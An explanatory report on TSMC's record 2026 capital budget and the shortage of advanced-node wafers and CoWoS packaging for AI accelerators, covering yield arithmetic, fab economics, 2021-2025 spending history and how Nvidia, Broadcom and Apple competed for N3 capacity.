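# TSMC's record 2026 capital spending and the shortage of AI chip capacity

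## How a contract chipmaker turns spending into AI chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, or maker of chips designed by other companies. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. On 15 January 2026 it reported a record quarterly profit and a plan to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment that year, more than in any previous year. In July it raised the plan to $60 billion to $64 billion, but its chief executive told analysts on that month's earnings call that the gap between demand and supply was still very big. The spending did little to ease the shortage quickly, mostly because of the physical work involved in making chips.

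TSMC opened in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 1987 and has never designed or sold a chip under its own name. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC presents this as a guarantee that it won't compete with its customers. The arrangement let chip designers do without their own factories, and in 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

### Who does what

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators (chips for training or running AI models), owns no chip factory. It designs graphics processing units (GPUs) and sends the layouts to TSMC. Broadcom sells networking chips and helps other companies turn their accelerator designs into ones a foundry can manufacture. The best-known example is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Apple designs the processors in its phones and computers, so it needs many of the same production lines as the accelerator companies.

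An accelerator reads enormous quantities of data every second from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make these stacks. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package, though packaging specialists do some of this work. Server makers then build the packages into racks for cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

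TSMC's executives call the cloud providers their "customers' customers". In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that cloud providers were also asking TSMC directly for capacity.

TSMC's "high-performance computing" (HPC) category brought in 58% of its 2025 revenue, but it includes chips for personal computers, tablets, game consoles and base stations as well as AI. Wei put the share from AI accelerators alone at a high-teens percentage.

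### Wafers, nodes and yield

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. The factory, or fab, builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it from a template (the mask) and etch the pattern into the film. After many rounds, the wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles, each called a die.

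The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, or EUV. It is hard to print features much smaller than the wavelength of the light used. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Older machines use light of 193 nanometres, so they can print the smallest features only by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. TSMC's nodes have names such as N7, N5, N3 and N2, and a smaller number means a newer node. The numbers look like nanometre measurements, but they no longer match the size of any particular part of a transistor. A newer node fits more transistors in the same area and uses less power for the same work. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described the next full step after N2, called A14, which should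 reach volume production in 2028. He expected it to run 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or to use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, with close to 20% more density.

TSMC calls N7 and everything newer "advanced technologies", and these brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025. The newest node rarely brings in the largest share. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 it supplied 3% of wafer revenue, compared with 30% for N3 and 33% for N5.

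A speck of dust, a flaw in the mask or a layer slightly out of line with the one below can ruin a die. Yield is the share of dies that work, and engineers spend years raising it. According to the technology chapter of its 2025 annual report, TSMC worked that year to reduce misalignment between layers and defects in materials, and also worked on new protective films for its masks.

### From one wafer to 22 accelerators

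A standard formula estimates how many whole dies fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

For a large AI die of 800 square millimetres on a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 88.4 and the second is 23.6, which leaves 64 whole dies. If 70% of them work, the wafer yields about 45 usable dies. If each accelerator needs two, as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs do, that is enough for about 22 accelerators.

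The 70% in this illustration is an assumption. TSMC discloses some yields, such as close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory test circuit for A14, but that is a poor guide to the yield of an 800-square-millimetre die. Designers can salvage some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, and packaging destroys some good ones.

Larger dies reduce a wafer's output because fewer of them fit and each is more likely to contain a defect. A simple model that assumes defects are scattered at random gives a yield of e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 70% at 800 square millimetres implies about 0.045 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, dies of 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor, would yield 96%, and an estimated 640 would fit on a wafer. The wafer that gives 22 accelerators could therefore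 have given about 610 phone chips.

A foundry therefore treats better yield as a kind of new capacity. If 80% of the large dies worked, the wafer would supply 25 accelerators instead of 22 without the foundry buying another machine.

On these assumptions, a million accelerators need about 45,000 wafers. That is a small share of TSMC's total capacity for 2025, which the company puts at more than 17 million 300 mm wafers or their equivalent. But the total covers every node the company runs, including old lines that make sensors and power-management chips and can't make accelerators. Only a fraction of the lines can, and they also make chips for phones, computers and networking equipment.

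### Packaging

The 22 pairs of dies still have to be packaged with memory to become accelerators. TSMC mainly does this with CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which places the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, and then mounts the assembly on a base that connects to the circuit board. The dense wiring lets data move between memory and processor far faster than a circuit board would.

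Packaging also lets designers use more silicon than lithography allows in a single die. Lithography machines expose a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, and a die can't normally be larger than that, so designers who want more silicon have to join several dies. Engineers measure the resulting packages in "reticles", multiples of the maximum field. TSMC has made CoWoS packages of 3.5 reticles, about 3,000 square millimetres, since 2024. It expected to qualify a 5.5-reticle version in 2026 and was developing a 9.5-reticle one. Bigger packages take up more room on the packaging line, so the same line finishes fewer of them, and demand for packaging can grow even if the number of accelerators doesn't.

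Whichever input is scarcest (working dies, memory, packaging or testing) limits the number of finished accelerators, and the scarcest input changes over time. In July 2026 Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He added that testers, the machines that check chips, had run short because some new products need much more testing, and that TSMC was moving money towards them. Earlier in the same call, Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, had told investors that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion plans, thanks to early work with tool suppliers. His remark seems slightly at odds with the tester shortage Wei described.

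### Why new supply takes years

A factory paid for today won't supply more accelerators by next spring. The foundry first needs land with enough water and electricity, and then permits. Wei said in January that he worried about Taiwan's electricity supply before anyone else's. Builders put up the shell and the clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. The systems for power, gases, chemicals and very pure water go in next, followed by the tools. Engineers run trial wafers until the new line matches an established one, a stage the industry calls qualification, and customers check the chips. After that, the fab ramps up, adding wafers month by month while the yield climbs.

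In January 2026 TSMC's site in Arizona showed nearly all of these stages at once. One fab had been in volume production since late 2024. A second had a finished building and was due to receive its tools during 2026. TSMC had brought that fab's schedule forward, but volume production was not expected until the second half of 2027. A third fab was under construction. TSMC was still applying for permits for a fourth and for the site's first advanced packaging plant. It had also just bought a second large plot nearby.

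Wei estimates that a new fab generally takes two to three years, so the 2026 budget could add almost nothing to that year's output. New process technology takes longer. In July, he estimated that a new node now takes more than five years to go from development to high-volume production, and that A14 takes five to seven. Customers can't avoid the wait by moving a finished design to another foundry, because a design fits only one foundry's process.

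TSMC can add capacity sooner at its existing fabs, where it gets more output from its tools and converts N5 equipment to N3 work. The floor space and machines in those fabs limit how much this can help.

### Why an idle fab is dangerous

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on factories and equipment that will be used for years. TSMC's capex in 2025 was $40.9 billion. Its capital budget is the capex it tells investors to expect in a calendar year. TSMC gives the budget as a range and can revise it, as it did in 2026.

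Capex reduces profit gradually, because accountants spread the price of a machine over its working life as a yearly charge called depreciation. The charge is the same whether the machine runs day and night or stands still, so profit depends heavily on utilisation, the share of a fab's capacity in use.

The effect shows in gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after subtracting the cost of making the goods. TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* report revenue of NT$3,809 billion for 2025 and costs of NT$1,528 billion. That left a gross profit of NT$2,281 billion, or a gross margin of 60%.

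A hypothetical fab shows how a slump would affect that figure. It costs $10 billion, which the owner writes off evenly over five years, and can make 400,000 wafers a year. Each wafer sells for $20,000 and requires $3,000 in materials, power and other running costs.

| Utilisation | Revenue | Depreciation | Running costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.0bn | $2.0bn | $1.2bn | $4.8bn | 60% |
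| 50% | $4.0bn | $2.0bn | $0.6bn | $1.4bn | 35% |
| 25% | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $0.3bn | −$0.3bn | −15% |

Halving the orders cuts gross profit by about 70%. A real fab's gross profit would probably fall further, because the fab can't cut its engineering staff by half and customers ask for lower prices in a slump.

Higher utilisation raises margins. TSMC's gross margin rose by 3.8 percentage points in 2025, and Huang named higher utilisation first among the reasons, along with cost improvements. New nodes lower the margin at first, because a fab that is still ramping up spreads heavy depreciation over few wafers. N3 was in its fourth year of volume production in 2025, yet Huang expected its margin to reach the company average only in 2026. He also told investors that the start of N2 production would take two to three percentage points off the 2026 margin. Utilisation matters more with each generation,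 because N2 capacity costs substantially more to install than capacity for the same monthly output of N3 wafers.

A foundry commits its money two or three years before it produces the first chip, and must keep paying off the machines for years afterwards, while its customers' plans can change within a quarter. But cutting back is also risky. In the risk section of its 2024 annual report, TSMC warned that it might have to shut some lines temporarily when demand fell, and might then fail to restore the capacity in time for a sudden recovery.

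TSMC's planners try to reduce the danger by estimating demand from both the broad market trend and individual customers' requests. Wei doubts the total of those requests. He told investors in July that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but that all the truths together were "not a truth", because every chief executive plans aggressively. His staff were also checking the data centres' buildings and racks to make sure the chips would be used rather than stored.

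## 2021 to 2025: TSMC's spending stood still, then rose

A new fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's capacity in January 2026 depended largely on what it had spent by 2023 and 2024. Its capital spending rose in 2022, then fell back to about its 2021 level in 2023 and stayed there in 2024, even though revenue in 2024 was 59% higher than in 2021. Spending rose again in 2025.

| Year | Capex | Revenue |
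|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30.0bn | $56.8bn |
| 2022 | $36.3bn | $75.9bn |
| 2023 | $30.5bn | $69.3bn |
| 2024 | $29.8bn | $90.1bn |
| 2025 | $40.9bn | $122bn |

TSMC put its capex for 2021 to 2025 at $167 billion, with $101 billion of that in the last three years. It spent 53% of its revenue on factories and equipment in 2021, and about a third in 2024 and 2025.

### The pandemic surge

Many kinds of chips were in short supply in 2021. In its letter to shareholders for the year, TSMC said that people working and studying at home wanted more electronics and that companies worried about disrupted deliveries. The shortage forced carmakers to cut production, Daily Sabah reported in January 2022. TSMC shipped 14.2 million wafers in 2021, up from 12.4 million in 2020, and raised its capital spending to $30 billion.

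TSMC's management expected the demand to outlast the pandemic. In the same letter, it described "a period of higher structural growth" and attributed it to 5G mobile networks and high-performance computing. In 2021 the company also laid out a plan to spend $100 billion over three years, as Bruce Lu, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, recalled on the January 2026 earnings call.

Some customers paid in advance to reserve capacity. TSMC either refunds these payments or deducts them from the customer's later bills. At the end of 2023, it still held NT$278 billion (about $9 billion) of this money, according to its annual filing for that year.

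In the *TSM Q4 2021 Earnings Call*, held in January 2022, TSMC set a capital budget of $40 billion to $44 billion for 2022. It planned to spend 70% to 80% of that on advanced process technologies and about 10% on advanced packaging and mask making combined.

### The slump of 2023

TSMC spent less than that. Pandemic demand receded in the second half of 2022, and chip buyers began to use up their stocks before ordering more, which the industry calls an inventory correction. In October TSMC cut the year's budget by at least 10%, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC plans capital expenditure of $32-36 bn for 2023*, and it spent $36.3 billion over the full year.

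As in 2022, TSMC spent less than it had planned in 2023: $30.5 billion, compared with a budget of $32 billion to $36 billion. Its quarterly spending fell from $9.9 billion at the start of the year to $5.2 billion at the end (TSMC, 2024). Huang said that TSMC had tightened its spending because of "near-term uncertainties", Mobile World Live reported. TSMC still spent almost $97 billion from 2021 to 2023, close to the $100 billion it had planned.

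TSMC had little reason to hurry new fabs in 2023, when a quarter or more of its capacity was idle. Early that year it expected to ship 14 million to 15 million wafers, but it shipped 12.0 million, 21% fewer than in 2022. That was 71% to 75% of its stated capacity of 16 million to 17 million, whereas the fabs had been close to full in 2022. Gross margin fell from 59.6% in 2022 to 54.4% in 2023, which the company blamed on lower utilisation and the costs of starting N3 production.

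### AI orders arrive during the slump

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during this downturn. The chatbot's success led cloud providers and AI companies to order far more accelerators, but TSMC's HPC revenue barely rose at first, from NT$932 billion in 2022 to NT$935 billion in 2023. In early 2023 the company still expected weaker demand from makers of data-centre chips and from the PC and smartphone markets, according to The Next Platform's *The Highly Profitable Chip Making Monopoly Called TSMC*.

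Weak sales of PC and ordinary server chips, which TSMC also counts as high-performance computing (HPC), probably hid the growth in accelerators. HPC revenue rose more clearly in the last quarter of 2023, when it was 17% higher than in the previous quarter.

By January 2024 TSMC was more optimistic about sales, but its budget stayed flat. Wei forecast that revenue would grow 20% to 25% that year, and the company planned to spend $28 billion to $32 billion. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that revenue grew 30%, to $90.1 billion. TSMC had underestimated demand even one year ahead, and its spending decisions had to meet demand two or three years ahead.

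TSMC's capital spending was $5.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 (TSMC, 2024). By the fourth quarter it had reached $11.2 billion (*TSM Q4 2024 Earnings Call*), more than double the amount a year earlier. Spending therefore began to recover before the end of 2024, although that year's total was slightly lower than 2023's. In January 2025 TSMC set a budget of $38 billion to $42 billion.

Idle capacity probably helps explain how TSMC's revenue grew so much without more capex, since the company could fill existing lines before it needed new ones. Customers also moved to newer nodes, where each wafer costs more. Advanced technologies rose from 50% of wafer revenue in 2021 to 74% in 2025. Both factors would have let revenue grow faster than spending for a while, but the gains from idle capacity would end once those lines were full.

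Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, later traced the shortage to these flat years. The timing fits, because fabs started in 2023 and 2024 would have begun adding output between 2025 and 2027. But the spending totals don't show how much AI chip capacity TSMC gave up. Even in 2023 it spent mainly on N3 and N5, two of the nodes that AI chips use. Tools became more expensive, though, so $30 billion probably bought less capacity in 2024 than in 2021.

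### From packaging to wafers

The AI orders strained packaging before they strained wafer production. Large accelerators need CoWoS or similar packaging, while most other chips don't, so TSMC entered 2023 with few lines for it. Packaging and mask making again shared only about 10% of that year's capital budget. In January 2023, *TSMC Says They Will Sidestep The Recession*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described packaging revenue as growing more slowly than revenue from the silicon itself.

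Wafers were easier to get in 2023. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator AI companies most wanted that year, used a process from the N5 family, and the slump had left spare capacity in TSMC's fabs. But the H100 also needed CoWoS packaging, and spare wafer capacity could not make up for the shortage of it.

TSMC then built packaging lines quickly. In TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan recalled that the company had talked a year earlier about doubling CoWoS capacity. TSMC was still expanding packaging for Nvidia in January 2025, according to heise online's *Expensive wafers bring TSMC a record year*. Advanced packaging grew from about 8% of revenue in 2024 to slightly over 10% in 2025, so packaging sales rose from roughly $7 billion to more than $12 billion. Its share of capex also grew. Huang said that packaging had once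 taken 10% or less, while packaging, testing, mask making and related items together now took 10% to 20%.

More packaging capacity let customers use more dies, and by 2025 the newest wafers were also running short. N3 accounted for 6% of wafer revenue in 2023 and 24% in 2025. On the October 2025 call, Laura Chen of Citigroup described N3 as very tight and asked whether TSMC would add new N3 capacity. Wei answered that the company would get more out of its N5 and N3 lines but would use its new buildings for N2. Any additional N3 wafers would therefore have to come from conversions and productivity gains.

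On that call, Wei described both the "front end" (wafer production) and the "back end" (packaging and testing) as very tight. Three months later, on the January 2026 call, he said the bottleneck was "TSMC's wafer supply". The two remarks suggest that wafers became the main limit during 2025, or by January 2026 at the latest.

They don't settle the date, though. In January Wei was asked how many gigawatts of data centres TSMC's chips could support, and he compared wafers with electricity, not with packaging. TSMC's actions are better evidence that wafers had become scarce. It was converting N5 equipment to N3 work and bringing forward its fab schedules, which would have helped little if packaging alone had been holding customers back. But packaging hadn't become plentiful. Hariharan told Wei in October that even the doubled CoWoS capacity seemed too small, and Wei said only that he was trying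 to narrow the gap.

TSMC as a whole still had spare capacity. In its 2024 annual report, it expected to ship 14 million to 15 million wafers in 2025, out of a capacity of 17 million to 18 million. The unused capacity was presumably mostly at older nodes, so a customer could be short of N3 wafers while other TSMC lines sat idle.

### What investors heard in October 2025

On 16 October 2025 Wei told investors that AI demand was stronger than he had thought three months earlier. TSMC had forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would grow about 45% a year from 2024 to 2029, or more than sixfold overall. Wei now expected "a little bit better than that" and promised an update early in 2026.

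As evidence, Wei said that cloud providers were asking TSMC directly for capacity and that the number of tokens (the small pieces of text and other data that AI models process) was growing exponentially. Lu objected that if tokens were growing much faster than TSMC's AI revenue, the gap would keep widening. Wei replied that newer nodes and better chip designs let each generation of chips process far more tokens, so the two growth rates could differ without causing a shortage of computing.

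Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, asked how TSMC was controlling the risk of building too much, given that AI demand was harder to predict than demand for phones and PCs had been. Wei agreed that AI demand was very hard to forecast at such an early stage. He said the main change in TSMC's method was that it now also asked its customers' customers how they used AI in products such as search engines and social media.

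TSMC expected its 2025 revenue to grow by close to a mid-30s percentage in dollars. It raised the low end of its capex forecast from $38 billion to $40 billion and kept the high end at $42 billion. For the fourth quarter, it forecast revenue of $32.2 billion to $33.4 billion and a gross margin of 59% to 61%. The midpoint of that revenue range was 1% lower than third-quarter revenue but 22% higher than revenue a year earlier.

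Analysts asked about spending in 2026. Hariharan pointed out that revenue had grown by 50% since its previous peak in 2022, while capex had grown by only about 10%. (By the final figures for 2025, revenue had grown by 61% and capex by 13%.) He said TSMC had raised capex significantly in earlier cycles to prepare for a new node, and asked whether investors should expect much higher spending over the next couple of years.

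Huang answered cautiously that if TSMC did its job well, revenue would grow faster than capex, and that a company of its size was unlikely to raise its spending suddenly in any one year. This was a strange thing to say in October 2025, when TSMC was on course to raise capex by more than a third that year. Hariharan pressed him, suggesting that spending was likely "to grow quite a bit" given customers' requests. Huang did not disagree. He said that higher capex always went with better growth prospects, that 2026 looked healthy and that TSMC would continue to invest.

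None of the analysts on the call named a figure for 2026 capital spending. They had reason to expect more than 2025's $40 billion to $42 billion, but little in Huang's comments suggested another increase as large as that year's. Wei withheld the 2026 target for CoWoS capacity. Lin ended her questions by saying she looked forward to the capex guidance in January.

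## November 2025 to March 2026: Nvidia and Broadcom ask for more than TSMC can make

Three weeks after TSMC's October earnings call, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, flew to Taiwan and asked Wei for more wafers. Broadcom was asking for more capacity too, and TSMC reportedly told both companies that it couldn't supply everything they wanted. The evidence for Nvidia's request is much stronger than for Broadcom's. There is no confirmed figure for how many wafers either company requested or TSMC refused.

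### Nvidia's request

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dinner with his TSMC counterpart, Wei, on Friday 7 November 2025, and the next day both men attended TSMC's annual sports day in Hsinchu. Wei told reporters there that Huang had "asked for wafers" but that the number was confidential (Reuters, *Nvidia CEO*, 2025). *Nvidia CEO asks Taiwan's TSMC for more wafers* (Wu, Bloomberg, 2025) reported that Huang had confirmed the request himself.

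Jensen Huang publicly praised TSMC's support and explained that Blackwell, Nvidia's current generation of accelerators, needed many chips besides the GPU, including central processors and network switches. His request for wafers in particular suggests that packaging was no longer Nvidia's only difficulty by early November.

Two days later, TechNode's *NVIDIA CEO visits Taiwan to secure additional AI chip orders* (2025) gave a possible figure. It cited the Chinese-language site Icsmart, which reported a plan to raise N3 output at one fab in southern Taiwan from 100,000 to 160,000 wafers a month, with more than 35,000 of the extra wafers going to Nvidia. At 22 accelerators per wafer, as in the earlier illustration, 35,000 wafers would make about 770,000 accelerators a month.

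The figure is unconfirmed, and there are reasons to doubt it. TechNode described the increase as 50%, but going from 100,000 to 160,000 is a 60% increase. It also linked the N3 wafers partly to Blackwell Ultra, although Blackwell GPUs use an older process from the N5 family. And since TSMC was keeping its new buildings for N2, such a large increase would have had to come from existing lines. Even if the figure is right, it is only the amount TSMC agreed to make, and Nvidia may have asked for far more.

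At an awards ceremony in San Jose on 20 November, Wei estimated that TSMC's advanced-node capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand*. He presumably meant that they wanted about three times as much as TSMC could make. These were plans rather than orders, and customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, which is partly why TSMC checks their requests.

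### Broadcom's requests and TSMC's answer

Broadcom places the manufacturing orders for Google's TPUs. Two people with direct knowledge of the discussions told Qianer Liu of The Information, a technology news site, that Broadcom had repeatedly asked TSMC for more capacity in recent months. They also said TSMC had told both Broadcom and Nvidia that it could not give them as much as they wanted. Newsquawk's *TSMC (TSM) can't make AI chips fast enough* (2026), a bulletin for traders, relayed the report on 14 January 2026, the day before TSMC announced its results.

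Broadcom had good reason to ask for more capacity. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), forecast a huge increase in TPU shipments in 2026, driven by Google's own needs and by outside customers, including the AI company Anthropic.

Liu's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge whether they worked for a company that would benefit from the story. Their account is plausible, though, because Wei had been describing capacity as very tight since October. It is also fairly modest, because TSMC could have given both companies much more capacity than the year before and still have refused part of what they asked for.

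### "Silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck"

On TSMC's January earnings call, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked whether a lack of electricity might hold back new data centres. Wei answered that he had asked a cloud provider the same question. The provider told him that it had begun planning its power supply five or six years earlier. It said that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" now, and asked him to solve that problem before turning to the others.

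TSMC had also looked at the supply of power-station turbines, server racks and cooling systems. Wei said all of these were fine so far.

Wei was repeating what one unnamed company had told him, and a company that wants more chips has an incentive to tell its supplier that chips are the problem. The largest cloud providers may also find it easier to get electricity than smaller firms that started looking later. But Chiam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in March. They argued that packaging and power had each been the main limit at times since 2022, and that the industry had now entered a "silicon shortage phase", with too little capacity for both advanced processors and memory.

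### What Jensen Huang expected to double

Jensen Huang returned to Taipei in late January and held a dinner for Nvidia's suppliers on the 31st, which Wei attended. Outside the restaurant, Huang told reporters that TSMC had to work very hard that year because Nvidia needed a lot of wafers. He also talked about doubling, but news outlets reported this remark differently.

The South China Morning Post, as quoted by the blog Climateer Invest (2026), reported that Nvidia alone could require TSMC to more than double its capacity in the next decade. Chang, Chiang and Kao (2026), in *AI demand could more than double TSMC capacity* for Taiwan's Central News Agency, instead reported that TSMC would probably increase its total capacity by well over 100% in ten years and, separately, that Nvidia's own demand would more than double.

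The agency's version is probably closer to what he said. PC Gamer's *TSMC needs to work very hard this year* quotes him as saying that "TSMC will likely increase their capacity by much more than 100%" over the next ten years. The quoted sentence doesn't attribute the whole increase to Nvidia.

The difference is large. Nvidia provided about 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If its orders doubled and everyone else's stayed the same, TSMC's sales would grow by about 19%. For Nvidia alone to double them, its orders would have to grow to more than six times their 2025 level, or by about 20% a year for ten years. (Revenue is only a rough guide to wafers, because Nvidia buys expensive ones.)

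Doubling total capacity in ten years requires growth of only about 7% a year, though that is faster than TSMC's roughly 3% a year between 2023 and 2025. The forecast therefore implied a long expansion, but it was little help in estimating how many wafers Nvidia was short of in 2026.

### Broadcom in March

On 24 March, Natarajan Ramachandran, a director of product marketing at Broadcom, told reporters in Taipei that TSMC was hitting its limits (Lee, 2026, *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck*). He said that until a few years earlier he would have called TSMC's capacity "infinite". TSMC was adding capacity into 2027, he said, but the shortage had "kind of choked the supply chain in 2026". He said lasers and printed circuit boards were also in short supply.

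Ramachandran is a named source at one of the companies in Liu's report, so his remarks make it more credible, but they don't confirm it. He works in the division that makes chips for network links, and he didn't discuss TPU orders or what TSMC had told Broadcom.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had sounded more confident about supply. He told investors on the company's latest earnings call that it had secured leading-edge wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging substrates for 2026 to 2028, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026). Both statements could be true if Broadcom had secured enough for its existing commitments but not for all the extra chips it could sell. Tan also had an obvious reason to reassure investors.

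### Why everyone wanted N3

Nvidia and Broadcom were asking for many of the same wafers. Earlier accelerators had mostly used the N5 family while Apple and other makers of phone and computer chips filled the N3 lines. In 2026 all the main accelerator families were moving to N3 at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues list these users of N3, among others:

| Company | Chips that use N3 |
|---|---|
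| Nvidia | Rubin GPUs, Vera processors, NVLink 6 network switches |
| Google, through Broadcom | TPU v7 and v8 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 accelerators |
| AMD | MI350X accelerators and parts of the MI400 |
| Apple | A17 to A19 iPhone processors, M3 to M5 Mac processors |
| Qualcomm and MediaTek | High-end phone processors |
| Intel | Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors |

Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin GPUs in 2026, so it still needed large numbers of N5-family wafers. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of the year, partly by sending some manufacturing steps to other fabs. TSMC couldn't install more machines because it had run out of clean-room space.

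### Apple loses its guarantee

Apple had been TSMC's most important customer for most of the previous decade and apparently had unusual privileges. Although the exact terms were unknown, an older SemiAnalysis article concluded that Apple didn't pay deposits for capacity as other customers did, and that it could move its orders around within a year without an apparent penalty. In return, Apple took large volumes of each new node in its first year, when few other customers were ready. Its promises to buy made new fabs less risky for TSMC. For more than a decade, according to a later SemiAnalysis article, no other company could support new capacity on that scale, but now Nvidia could as well.

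Just after TSMC's January results, the journalist Tim Culpan published *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* in his newsletter, Culpium. His sources told him that Apple no longer had a guaranteed place in TSMC's fabs and now had to compete for capacity. The article also describes Wei's visit to Apple's headquarters in August 2025, when he told executives to expect the largest price rise in years.

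These sources were also anonymous. The article doesn't identify an Apple order that TSMC turned down or delayed, so Apple may have lost a guarantee without losing any wafers. But flexible terms like Apple's are easiest to offer when a fab has spare capacity. Once the N3 lines were full, TSMC could have added wafers to Apple's order only by taking them from another customer's.

Nvidia was already clearly catching up with Apple as a buyer. When Culpan asked about the ranking, Wendell Huang replied, "We don't discuss that." But Jensen Huang discussed it in an interview for the podcast *A Bit Personal with Jodi Shelton*, released in January, while recalling an early meeting with TSMC's founder, Morris Chang. Wang's *Nvidia overtakes Apple as TSMC's largest customer* reported that he added with a laugh that "Morris will be happy to know Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer now".

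TSMC's accounts for 2025 support him. According to a Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) posted on the SemiWiki forum, the accounts refer to the customers only as "client A" and "client B", and journalists inferred from Jensen Huang's remark that client A is Nvidia. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Surpasses Apple as TSMC’s Largest Revenue Contributor* gives the figures for Apple, the presumed client B.

| Customer | Share of TSMC revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Revenue, 2025 |
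|---|---|---|---|
| Client A (Nvidia) | 12% | 19% | NT$727bn |
| Client B (Apple) | 22% | 17% | NT$645bn |

The 22% for Apple matches the share TSMC reported for its largest customer in 2024. Since TSMC's revenue grew by 32% in Taiwan dollars, Apple must have spent about the same amount in both years, while Nvidia's spending roughly doubled. Nvidia accounted for about 40% of TSMC's growth. Some of the increase in Nvidia's spending came from higher wafer prices and more packaging, so Nvidia didn't necessarily receive twice as many chips.

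Apple still had considerable influence. Culpium reported that at least a dozen TSMC fabs made chips for Apple, whereas Nvidia's orders were concentrated at or near the newest nodes. Apple was also a major buyer of N2. But TSMC had designed its next process, A16, mainly for high-performance computing, and A14, which suits phones as well, wasn't due until 2028. Culpan expected that Apple would have to keep competing for capacity for another year or two.

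### How TSMC shares out wafers

TSMC has said little publicly about how it divides scarce capacity, but much of the division happens long before a shortage. In January, Wei said TSMC now starts working with customers at least two to three years ahead because designing for a new process has become so complicated. For chips due in 2026, that work would have started in 2023 and 2024. A customer that asked for more in November 2025 was competing for what TSMC could add at short notice, such as output from converted N5 tools, or for wafers that another customer had given up.

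Long contracts leave less capacity for customers who order later. Ramachandran told reporters that many customers were signing supply agreements of three to four years, though he was talking about suppliers in general. Customers in a hurry could pay more for a hot run, a batch that TSMC moves ahead in the queue.

In April, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Chiam and colleagues disagree, calling TSMC a "kingmaker" and writing that AI customers were getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. They think TSMC favours AI chips because they are larger, need more complex packaging and sell for higher prices, and because AI companies have committed to buying computing power for years ahead.

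Chiam and colleagues use a model to estimate that AI chips, including processors and network chips for AI servers, will make up just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phone makers had already planned to move their best chips to N2, which would free N3 wafers for AI, so the shift doesn't prove that TSMC is favouring AI customers. Chiam and colleagues accept that this explains part of the change, but think the N3 shortage is also pushing phone makers to move sooner.

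Wccftech's *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* gives a third account, citing a DIGITIMES report that only long-standing, "loyal" customers were getting N3 supply. This fits poorly with Culpan's reporting, since few customers have been as loyal as Apple.

Wei's statement could be accurate even though AI companies' share is growing. If TSMC applied the same rules to everyone, AI companies could still get most of the new wafers because they ordered more, committed for longer and accepted higher prices. The effect on a phone maker might be much the same as if TSMC had favoured AI companies.

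Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone makers would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If a quarter of those went to accelerators instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, provided there was enough memory and packaging. That is about six Rubin GPUs per wafer, compared with 22 in the earlier illustration, probably because each GPU also needs a share of the Vera processors and network switches made on N3.

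## 15 January 2026: the record fourth-quarter results

TSMC's profit grew much faster than its sales in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC (2026) reported net income of NT$505.74 billion, 35% more than a year earlier, on revenue of NT$1,046.09 billion ($33.73 billion). Revenue rose 20.5% in Taiwan dollars and 25.5% in US dollars.

Investors could already work out fourth-quarter revenue before the results came out, because TSMC publishes its sales every month and had reported a 2025 total of NT$3,809.05 billion on 9 January (TSMC, 2026). On 15 January they learned the profit, margins and forecasts.

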